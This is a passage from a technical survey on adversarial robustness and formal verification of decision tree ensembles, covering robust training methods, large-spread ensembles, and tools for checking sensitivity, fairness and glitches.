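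Without pruning, Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster than LT-Attack on four datasets, with the same success rate. On MNIST, the 10,000 attacks took 0.8 minutes with Veritas and 48 with LT-Attack. But Veritas searches for the highest score within a fixed distance, while LT-Attack reduces the example's distance from the original input. On the MNIST XGBoost models, where pixels could change by up to 0.3, the examples from Veritas were 0.289 away on average, while the nearest ones, according to the MILP, were 0.006 away.

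The mixed search is therefore suitable for measuring the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within a given distance, but not r*. If the pruned model has an example, the search returns it without checking whether the full model has a closer one. With the MILP on the same MNIST models, the average distance rose from 0.006 to 0.020, which would make the models look more than three times as robust as they are.

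## Training ensembles that are easy to verify, 2019 to 2025

Kantchelian and colleagues had already tried to harden a boosted model by adding adversarial examples to its training data. From 2019, other researchers changed how trees choose their splits, so that an attacker has to move an input further to change the prediction. These models are often more robust, but verifying them exactly is still NP-hard. In 2023, a group in Venice began to train ensembles with a structure that makes exact verification fast.

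### Choosing splits for the worst case

A decision tree grows from the root down. At each node, the learner tries many features and thresholds, scores each split by how well it separates the classes, and keeps the best one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, score each split after the most damaging shift of the training points:

choose feature j and threshold η to maximise min S(j, η, I′)

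S is the usual score, and the minimum is over every set I′ that an attacker can create by moving each training point at the node by at most ε in each feature.

Their illustration has ten points. A split on one feature classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can reduce accuracy to 0. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but no allowed shift changes that. An ordinary learner picks the first split, and the robust learner picks the second.

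Only points within ε of the threshold can change sides. But n such points can be divided between the two sides in up to 2^n ways, so Chen and colleagues approximate the worst division.

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduces GROOT, which scores splits by Gini impurity and uses a formula to compute the worst score an attacker can cause. For two classes, the Gini impurity of one side of a split is 0 when that side contains only one class and 0.5 when it contains equal numbers of both. The attacker wants both sides to have the same mix of classes, because the split then gives no information about the class.

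Suppose that only malicious points can move. Let L0 and R0 be the numbers of benign points on the left and right, L1 and R1 the malicious points that cannot cross the threshold, and I1 those that can. The attacker should place x of the movable points on the left:

x = (L0(R1 + I1) − L1R0) / (L0 + R0)

With L0 = 6, R0 = 2, L1 = R1 = 1 and I1 = 6, x is 5. The left side then has six points of each class and the right side has two of each. The impurity is 0.5, the same as without the split. If all six movable points had stayed on the right, the average impurity would have been 0.30 and the split would have looked useful.

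Because the formula takes constant time, GROOT's training time grows with the number of training points n as n log n, like that of an ordinary tree. Vos and Verwer give n² for the earlier method. GROOT also lets users set a separate limit for each feature and specify that only one class attacks, as in spam filtering, where only spammers have a reason to disguise themselves.

### Robust forests take as long to verify

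*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares eight training methods on six datasets, using at most 10,000 samples from each. Its authors tuned every method for both accuracy and robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly throughout the allowed distance. They then verified the models with the exact MILP. These are the median results of six methods on two of the datasets, one of card fraud and one of radar signals:

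| Method | Fraud: accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training | Radar: accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.32 s | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.15 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.20 s | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.19 s |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.51 s | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.53 s |
| Forest with Chen's splits | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.20 s | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.28 s |
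| Boosted trees with Chen's splits | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.14 s | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.29 s |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s | 0.92 | 0.90 | 36.4 s |

The large gain on the fraud data warrants some caution because the attack distance was chosen to change about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, but the forest in the table lost 87% of them. On the Adult income data, GROOT and an ordinary forest had the same robust accuracy of 0.84.

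Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. Within each dataset, the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Forests took roughly ten times as long as boosted trees, although the models differed in size. GROOT forests took about as long as ordinary ones. In a separate test on ordinary forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9, verification time grew roughly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees.

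Training time did not correlate with verification time in these experiments. GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while ensembles trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method were about ten times faster to verify than to train. Both times matter during tuning because every candidate model has to be trained and verified.

Robust splitting places each threshold where few training points can cross it, but it doesn't coordinate the trees. Two trees can still split the same feature at nearby values, so the attacker's best leaves in the two trees may be incompatible. These conflicts make exact verification hard.

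### Keeping thresholds apart

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) remove the conflicts during training. They call an ensemble large-spread for a distance k if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

An attacker can move a feature with value v only between v − k and v + k. This interval has length 2k, so it cannot contain thresholds from two different trees. Changing the feature therefore affects the path through at most one tree. To attack several trees, the attacker has to change different features for each, and these changes do not interfere with one another.

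Consider two trees whose values add up to a score, with the positive class above 0:

| Tree | Leaf values |
|---|---|
| A | −2 if x1 ≤ 6; +2 if x1 > 6 |
| B | −4 if x1 > 9; otherwise −1 if x2 ≤ 6 and +1 if x2 > 6 |

The input (5.5, 5.5) scores −3, and each feature can move by up to k = 1. Both trees split on x1, but their thresholds are 3 apart, which is more than 2k. Raising x1 to 6.1 adds 4 to A's value and leaves B's unchanged, because B's x1 threshold of 9 is out of reach. Raising x2 to 6.1 adds 2 to B's value. Together, these changes raise the score to −3 + 4 + 2 = +3, so the input is vulnerable.

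If B's threshold on x1 moves from 9 to 6, the best leaves within reach are still worth +2 and +1, but no input can reach both, because the first requires x1 > 6 and the second requires x1 ≤ 6. The highest score that any allowed input can reach is −1, so the original input is safe. Adding up the best leaves would give the wrong maximum, +3. In a large-spread ensemble, this sum is always correct for L-infinity perturbations.

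### Verifying a majority vote

In the 2023 models, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. For each tree, the verifier uses the single-tree method to find the distance from the input to the nearest point where that tree votes for a wrong class. It sorts these distances, takes just enough of the smallest to form a majority, and combines them. The combined distance is their maximum in L-infinity, their sum in L0 and L1, and the square root of the sum of their squares in L2.

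Suppose an ensemble has five trees, the three smallest distances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and k is 1. The combined distance is 0.5 in L-infinity, about 0.71 in L2 and 1.2 in L1. The input is therefore vulnerable in L-infinity and L2 but safe in L1.

For m trees with N nodes in total, verification takes on the order of N + m log m steps in any of these norms. Verification is this fast because all votes count equally, so the attacker's best targets are always the trees that need the smallest changes.

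### Pruning and altering a forest

In experiments by Calzavara and colleagues, any two trees from an ordinary forest violated the large-spread condition, because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds. Calzavara and colleagues also prove that finding a large-spread subset of a given size within a forest is NP-hard.

Their training method therefore alters trees as well as selecting them. It trains an ordinary forest several times larger than needed and starts the new ensemble with one random tree. It then repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts with the ensemble on the fewest features, and pushes apart any thresholds that are too close. With k = 1, for example, thresholds at 6 and 6.5 might move to 4.8 and 7.7. Moving thresholds can create new conflicts, so the method repeats the repair up to a set number of times and discards the tree if conflicts remain. To include more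 trees, it can also divide the features into groups and train a separate part of the ensemble on each group.

The table compares these ensembles with ordinary forests of the same size (101 trees of depth up to 6) at the largest L-infinity distance tested. The image tasks are telling T-shirts from dresses and 2s from 6s, and REWEMA is a malware dataset. The ranges show lower and upper bounds because silva left some inputs undecided.

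| Dataset | k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On the image data, robustness rose by much more than accuracy fell. On Webspam, the model lost nine points of accuracy and gained one point of robust accuracy. Smaller ensembles of 25 trees with depth up to 4 lost at most two points of accuracy on any dataset, which suggests that the restriction reduces accuracy more as the ensemble grows.

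Verifying the large-spread MNIST model on the whole test set took 129 seconds and 0.03 GB of memory with CARVE, the group's own tool. On the ordinary forest, with a limit of 60 seconds per image, silva took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 GB, and left 190 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 undecided. Silva can also verify large-spread models but was not run on one, so the results don't show how much of the speedup comes from the model's structure and how much from the new algorithm.

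Making ensembles easy to verify shifts some of the computation from verification to training. Ensembles of 75 trees took at most 145 seconds to train, but the 101-tree Webspam model took 1,835 seconds at the largest distance.

### Boosted trees and the attacker's budget

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from majority votes, which ignore how strongly each tree favours a class, to models that add up leaf values. The best trees to attack are harder to identify in these models, because a small change to the input may barely affect the score while a larger one may affect it a lot. The paper defines a leaf's adversarial gain as how far reaching that leaf would move the score towards the wrong class.

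Against a large-spread ensemble, an L-infinity attacker can take the best reachable leaf of every tree at once. The single-level bound from the merging method is therefore exact, and verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

The four-tree ensemble is not large-spread for any distance, because T1 and T4 share the threshold x1 = 6. Merging T1, T2 and T4 into one tree solves this without changing any score. The merged tree is worth −2 if x1 ≤ 4, −3 in the middle interval and −2 if x1 > 6. T3 tests only x2, so the two trees share no feature. From (5,5), the attacker has these options:

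| Change | Distance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| x1 leaves the middle interval | 1 | 1 |
| x2 passes 6 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 passes 9 | 4 | 4 |
| x2 passes 12 | 7 | 5 |

The score starts at −4, so the attacker needs a gain of at least 5. In L-infinity, a distance of 4 is enough for both the first and third changes, so r* = 4 as before.

In L1, the changes share one budget, so choosing among them is a knapsack problem in which each tree offers several items and the attacker can take at most one. Let G(i, q) be the highest gain from the first i trees with a budget of q. Then G(i, q) is the larger of two values:

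- G(i − 1, q), which leaves tree i alone
- the highest value of G(i − 1, q − c) + g over the leaves of tree i, where c ≤ q is a leaf's distance and g its gain

| Budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged tree only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both trees | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The gain first reaches 5 at a budget of 5, so r* in L1 is 5. For L2, the program uses squared distances. If distances are not whole numbers, it multiplies them by a power of ten, and each extra decimal place makes the table ten times longer. Rounding distances down and the budget up keeps the table short and the certificate valid, as in the stump method of Wang and colleagues.

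The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the numerical value of the budget rather than in its number of digits. A polynomial algorithm for L1 or L2 is unlikely, because verification in these norms remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. This follows from the knapsack proof of Wang and colleagues, which gives every stump its own feature and therefore constructs a large-spread ensemble.

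Calzavara and colleagues also state that the problem is NP-hard in L0, but their proof has a gap. The proof turns each number s from a subset-sum problem into a tree that tests s features, so a 30-digit number would need a tree with at least 10^29 nodes, which cannot be built in polynomial time. Their dynamic program in fact runs in polynomial time for L0, because a budget larger than the number of features gives the attacker no further advantage.

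To train these models, they modified LightGBM, a boosting library. Once a tree splits a feature at a threshold, later trees cannot split that feature within 2k of that threshold. Under the L0 norm, an attacker can change a feature to any value, so no two trees can share a feature.

### What the restriction costs

The trees may run out of thresholds. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can split on it when k is 0.015, five when k is 0.1, and two when k is 0.3. Later trees may have no useful splits left, and training may stop early.

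Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge this risk and answer it with experiments. They tuned ordinary and large-spread boosted models separately, with up to 500 trees and 256 leaves per tree. At the largest distances tested, the results were:

| Dataset | Norm and k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.47 to 0.89 | 0.88 |
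| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Webspam | L-infinity, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | L0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | L0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.84 |
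| Webspam | L1, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.89 |

Accuracy fell by at most three points. Boosting reduced the accuracy loss of the 2023 models, probably because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In a direct comparison on Webspam with 101 trees and k = 0.0006, boosting raised the large-spread model's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.97 and its robust accuracy from 0.82 to 0.96.

The gain in robustness over ordinary boosted models is less certain. It is clear on MNIST in L-infinity and L0, but on Fashion-MNIST and Webspam in L-infinity, silva left so many inputs undecided within its ten-second limit that the ordinary model could be slightly more robust than the large-spread one.

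On Fashion-MNIST, the large-spread model was less robust than the ordinary one under the L1 norm. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to large-spread models that ended up noticeably smaller than the ordinary ones, so the limit on size can reduce robustness. They suggest tuning for robustness as well as accuracy, which is practical when verification takes seconds.

Verifying 500 Fashion-MNIST inputs at k = 0.015 took 3,448 seconds with silva on an ordinary model and 4 seconds with the new tool on a large-spread model of the same size. On Webspam with the L0 norm, the MILP method took 902 seconds and the new tool took 2. But on MNIST with the L-infinity norm, silva took only 1 to 4 seconds and was never slower than the new tool.

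All three datasets have at least 254 features, which leaves room for separate thresholds. Large-spread models lost at most two points of accuracy on two Twitter spam datasets, which are a harder test because they have only 15 and 25 features. In one test on the dataset of spam links, thresholds in different trees had to be more than three standard deviations apart on every feature, and accuracy still did not fall measurably. However, the models for this dataset recognised spam poorly until the researchers gave spam examples more weight in training.

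The L-infinity distances in these experiments were small. The largest on MNIST was 0.03, a tenth of the 0.3 that Chen and colleagues used to train robust models on the full ten-digit task. A large-spread model guarantees fast, exact answers only up to the distance chosen in training. Beyond that distance, the single-level bound may no longer be exact.

Every experiment had only two classes. The reviewers who accepted the boosted-tree paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that its performance with more classes is unclear.

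## Checking a whole model instead of one input, 2020 to 2026

Certificates for a test set cover only inputs inside the certified balls, which may not include next week's loan application. A bank may also want to rule out a kind of behaviour for all possible inputs, such as giving different decisions to two applicants who differ only in gender.

In the four-tree ensemble, a local check at one input can miss a feature's effect elsewhere. At (5,5), the certificate is 4, and changing x1 alone cannot change the class. But (5,10) scores 0 and (7,10) scores +1, so the class depends on x1 when x2 is 10.

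The global question is whether any two inputs differ only slightly, or only in named features, and still get clearly different scores. If any difference in scores counted, the answer would almost always be yes, because a model that separates two classes by a continuous feature has a decision boundary, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* therefore adopts a confidence threshold κ from research on neural networks. A change of class counts as a violation only if the model gives its prediction for the first input a probability above κ.

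For boosted trees, the sigmoid function turns a score s into the probability of the positive class:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

In the small ensemble, only the scores −3 and −4 meet the confidence threshold κ = 0.9. Inputs with these scores have x2 at most 6, and a positive score requires x2 above 9, so the model is globally robust at any L-infinity distance up to 3. With κ = 0.7, it isn't robust at any distance, because where x1 is above 6, the score jumps from −1 to +1 at x2 = 9, and the confidence is 0.73 on both sides.

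### Two inputs in one search

Veritas could already handle pairs of inputs in 2020. Devos and colleagues state the general problem as follows:

maximise T2(x′) − T1(x), subject to constraints on x and x′

T1 and T2 can be the same model. If T1 always outputs 0, the problem becomes the ordinary search for one input. In the paper's example, an insurer's model estimates the health of its clients, and the constraints require the two inputs to describe middle-aged women who differ in a single attribute. Solving the problem once per attribute shows which attribute can change the estimate most.

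Each search state now holds two partial cliques, one for each input, and the search extends them in turn. A state's priority is an upper bound on the score of x′ minus a lower bound on the score of x. The search computes the upper bound as it does for one input, and the lower bound from the lowest available leaf values instead of the highest. It can still stop at any moment with a valid bound.

A complete state contains 2K leaves. The four-tree ensemble has 12 valid tuples, which form 144 ordered pairs, and the early bounds are looser. If only x1 may differ between the two inputs, their scores can differ by at most 1, but the first priority is 9 − (−7) = 16. Part of the excess comes from T3, which contributes +4 to one input's bound and −1 to the other's, although both inputs have the same x2. The search cannot fully correct this until it has chosen a T3 leaf for each input.

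In one experiment, Devos and colleagues fixed only part of the input. A model of 100 trees predicted how many views a YouTube video would get from the words in its title and description. With "epic" and "challenge" fixed, Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude.

### Sensitivity to named features

In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) call a model sensitive to a set of features F if changing only those features, by any amount, can change some input's class. The four-tree ensemble is sensitive to x1 because (5,10) and (7,10) differ only in x1 but get different classes.

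A pair can meet this definition with two scores close to 0, so Ahmad and colleagues add a confidence gap p. One input must have a probability of at least 0.5 + p for the positive class, and the other at most 0.5 − p. In terms of scores, one must be at least t and the other at most −t, where

t = ln((0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p))

Most of their experiments use p = 0.15, which gives probabilities of 65% and 35% and t ≈ 0.62. The four-tree ensemble is not sensitive to x1 at any gap above 0, because the scores are 0 and +1 wherever x1 changes the class. It is sensitive to x2 up to a gap of about 0.38, since (3,5) scores −3 and (3,13) scores +2.

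The problem is NP-complete even when F contains one feature and no tree is deeper than three levels. The proof again turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a tree, and adds one new variable with a clause of its own. If the new variable is false, its tree makes the total score negative. If the variable is true, the score is positive exactly when all the original clauses hold. Changing the new variable can therefore change the class exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

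*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for ensembles of stumps. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a target. Each number becomes a stump that adds either the number or 0. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 8, a final stump adds −8.5 or −7.5. Choosing 3 and 5 brings the total to −0.5 or +0.5, so the final feature decides the class. With a target of 7, no subset adds up to the target, so the final feature never changes the class.

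Unlike the fast L-infinity check for stumps around one input, this problem also requires choosing the values of the features outside F. However, the proof relies on numbers with many digits. If the leaf values are small whole numbers, dynamic programming over the possible totals solves the stump case quickly.

### Encoding and run times

SensPB, a tool by Ahmad and colleagues, uses a pseudo-Boolean solver, which handles sums of yes-or-no variables with whole-number weights. The encoding has two copies of every comparison in the model, one for each input, and sets the copies equal for all features outside F. In the check of the four-tree ensemble's sensitivity to x1, the two inputs share q6, q9 and q12 but have separate copies of p4 and p6.

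Leaf values are not whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies them by a precision factor and rounds them in the direction that makes a sensitive pair easier to find. If the solver finds no pair, the model is provably not sensitive at that gap. If it finds one, the scores may fall short of t by about 0.1 at the precision used in the experiments, but with p = 0.15 the two inputs still have different classes.

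The table gives the average time to check one feature, with a limit of one hour:

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | SensPB | SMT solver | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 6 | 11 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s | 2.5 s |
| diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| MNIST, two classes | 50 | 6 | 784 | 14.9 s | timeout | timeout |
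| ijcnn1* | 60 | 8 | 23 | 331 s | timeout | out of memory |
| HIGGS* | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 s | timeout | timeout |

(For the models with an asterisk, SensPB also reached the limit on at least one feature.)

The times for Veritas are not quite comparable, because it had to find the largest difference in scores rather than answer yes or no. Ahmad and colleagues therefore also ran it with early stopping, counting any sufficiently large difference as a success even if the predicted class stayed the same. On cod-rna, Veritas matched SensPB for none of the features in the same time, and for 37.5% of them after an hour.

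The cod-rna model was sensitive to all eight of its features. The standard breast-cancer model was sensitive to four of its 11 features, and the version trained for robustness was sensitive to two. A larger gap can make the search much slower. On ijcnn1, the search time rose from 17 seconds at p = 0.2 to 1,100 seconds at p = 0.4, perhaps because pairs that far apart are rarer.

### Restricting the search to plausible inputs

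A solver returns any pair of inputs that satisfies the constraints, even if the inputs are strange. Varshney and colleagues show a pair of images that an MNIST model classifies as a 3 and an 8, but both are meaningless blobs. In a more informative pair, both images look like a 3, but they differ in 20 pixels and the model classifies one as an 8. A developer can use such a pair to retrain the model.

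The same problem can arise with two features. In the four-tree ensemble, x1 changes the class only where x2 is between 9 and 12, so this sensitivity affects no real inputs if x2 never exceeds 9 in practice.

Varshney and colleagues steer the search towards the training data in two ways. The first uses an objective that multiplies how common each feature's value is. This treats the features as independent, so it can favour a combination such as age 20 with 30 years of work experience if both values are common separately. The second uses a constraint solver to find and exclude regions with little training data.

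An objective only ranks the available pairs, so a solver's proof that none exists still covers the whole input space. If the search excludes some regions, the proof doesn't cover them.

Their tool, SViM, uses an integer program because a pseudo-Boolean encoding is hard to combine with such objectives. A first version, based on the program of Kantchelian and colleagues, was slower than SensPB. After further optimisations, the program was about ten times faster than earlier methods and handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. The experiments cover 36 ensembles on 18 datasets, including models with more than two classes.

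Excluding rare inputs can also hide serious errors. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* checks models that predict where an earthquake will push the ground sideways, using data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch. Under one rule, a model must not predict this movement more than 2.5 km from a free face, such as a riverbank, when the shaking is weak. Only four sites in the data meet these conditions, so a data-aware search might skip such inputs.

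An XGBoost model with 82.5% accuracy broke this rule and the three others in the study. Forcing the predicted risk never to fall as shaking increases made the model follow only the rule about shaking, and reduced its accuracy to 69.3%. None of the 33 models tested both exceeded 80% accuracy and followed all four rules.

### Glitches

An adversarial example may lie just across a sensible decision boundary. A university that admits everyone above a certain grade may accept one applicant and reject another whose grade is almost the same. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* describes a more suspicious pattern, in which a model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

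Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, define a glitch by three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in one feature and have increasing values of it. The output must fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The glitch has a magnitude of at least α if

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x⁺) − f(x)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α

In the four-tree ensemble with x2 = 10, the score is +1 at x1 = 4, 0 at x1 = 5 and +1 at x1 = 6.1. This dip is a glitch of magnitude 1/2.1, or about 0.48. The score never falls as x2 rises, so x2 has no glitch. But an arbitrarily small step across x2 = 9 can change the class, so the model has adversarial examples there.

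Chandra and colleagues examined 258 ordinary robustness violations near 2,200 test inputs for an ijcnn1 model to see how often such violations are suspicious. In 35 cases, nearby training examples also had different labels, so a change of class was expected. In 137, the nearby training labels all agreed, and in 86 there were too few nearby examples to tell. Chandra and colleagues conclude that robustness violations would produce many false alarms, but the 35 expected cases are only 14% of the total. Glitches can also match the training data, as one of the paper's own examples does.

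In a clearer case, a breast-cancer model's predicted chance of malignancy drops sharply and then rises again within a tiny range of one feature, which measures indentations in cell outlines. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Finding a glitch is NP-complete for trees of depth 4. Vikriti, a search tool that uses MILP and SMT solvers, found glitches in almost every model the researchers examined. In most cases it could search ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 in about an hour and a half.

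### Measuring the share of inputs affected

BoxQTE, the tool from *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, computes the share of inputs that have no violating partner, counting only inputs whose confidence is above κ. This shows how much of the input space a problem affects, which a single sensitive pair cannot show.

Suppose x1 in the four-tree ensemble ranges from 0 to 10, x2 ranges from 0 to 15, and κ is 0.5, so all inputs count. If x1 is the protected feature and x2 must stay the same, violations occur exactly where x2 is between 9 and 12. That is 20% of the space, so the fair share is 80%. If x2 may also differ by up to 1, the affected range grows to 8 to 13, and the fair share falls to two thirds.

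BoxQTE computes these regions from pairs of tuple boxes with different classes. It extends one box by the allowed tolerance in each unprotected feature and intersects the result with the other box. An SMT solver finds the pairs that contain violations, so the tool does not have to list every pair. The affected regions can overlap, so the tool measures their union.

The tool also gives bounds before it finishes. If it has checked boxes that cover 60% of the space and found violations in 10% of the space, the share of the space where the model is fair must be between 50% and 90%. It checks large boxes first because they narrow this interval fastest. In one run, the interval was 0.014 wide after 250 seconds, compared with 0.605 without this ordering.

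On XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3, BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 test settings, in 131 seconds on average. The best of three versions of a method adapted from neural networks finished nine settings within the ten-minute limit. With age as the protected feature and no tolerance, the share found to be fair was 91.8% for a bank-marketing model and 99.96% for a credit model.

Although only 0.04% of the credit model's input space is affected, sampling from those regions gave 999,987 discriminatory inputs in 32 seconds, while the best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour. These percentages are based on treating every part of the input space as equally likely, so the bank model's 8.2% may not match the share of its customers affected. The number of box pairs also grows steeply with model size, and the experiments used at most 50 shallow trees.

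### Counting regions with XCount

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts sensitive regions instead of measuring their volume. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into a grid, and a region is sensitive if changing the chosen features can move its score by more than a gap G. The user also limits how many thresholds the change may cross.

This definition does not require the class to change. For x1 in the four-tree ensemble, crossing 4 or 6 always changes the score by 1. With G = 0.5 and one threshold crossed, all twelve rectangles are therefore sensitive, although the class changes in only three of them.

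The tool XCount represents trees as algebraic decision diagrams, which test one comparison at a time, merge identical parts and end in numbers. Adding all the trees into one diagram can exhaust memory, so XCount creates a separate subproblem for each pair of nearby intervals of the sensitive features. Fixing these intervals removes many branches. XCount then subtracts one version of each tree from the other, adds up the differences and keeps the regions where the total exceeds G.

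The subproblems overlap, so adding their counts would count some regions more than once. In the example, the two intervals on either side of x1 = 4 give eight regions, and so do the two on either side of x1 = 6. Both totals include the middle interval's four regions, so there are twelve distinct regions. XCount estimates the size of the union by sampling. Before it adds samples from a new subproblem, it deletes any earlier samples that the new subproblem also covers. When the sample grows too large, XCount discards each element with probability one half and adjusts the estimate accordingly.

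Naik and colleagues tested 3,194 problems on models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each tool had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, a general exact counter | 721 |
| ApproxMC, a general approximate counter | 579 |
| One decision diagram for the whole model | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many problems as Ganak, but fewer than half of the total. Its success rate fell below 50% for models with more than 400 thresholds.

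The user chooses the error limit and the confidence level. In these experiments, the estimate should be within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability. This guarantee covers sampling error in the number of regions, but not the rounding of leaf values to three decimal places in the experiments or how likely real inputs are to fall in those regions. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require sensitivity on at most 1% of the input space, but XCount would measure the percentage of regions, which can differ greatly in size.

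The published proof also has a gap, because it works only if the true count is at least a quarter of the sample limit, or about 1,640 regions at these settings. Below that, the algorithm as printed still draws a random number of samples. If two regions are sensitive, this number follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and the estimate is 0 about 14% of the time. Keeping every region until the sample is full would avoid the problem. In practice, where Ganak could provide an exact count, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it.

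Naik and colleagues also used XCount to study regularisation, which penalises complex models during training. On census income data, stronger L1 regularisation reduced the number of sensitive regions while accuracy stayed at about 86%. They interpret this as a sign of less overfitting. But the L1 penalty also shrinks the leaf values, and the gap stayed fixed at 0.5, so some regions may have dropped out of the count only because all the scores became smaller.
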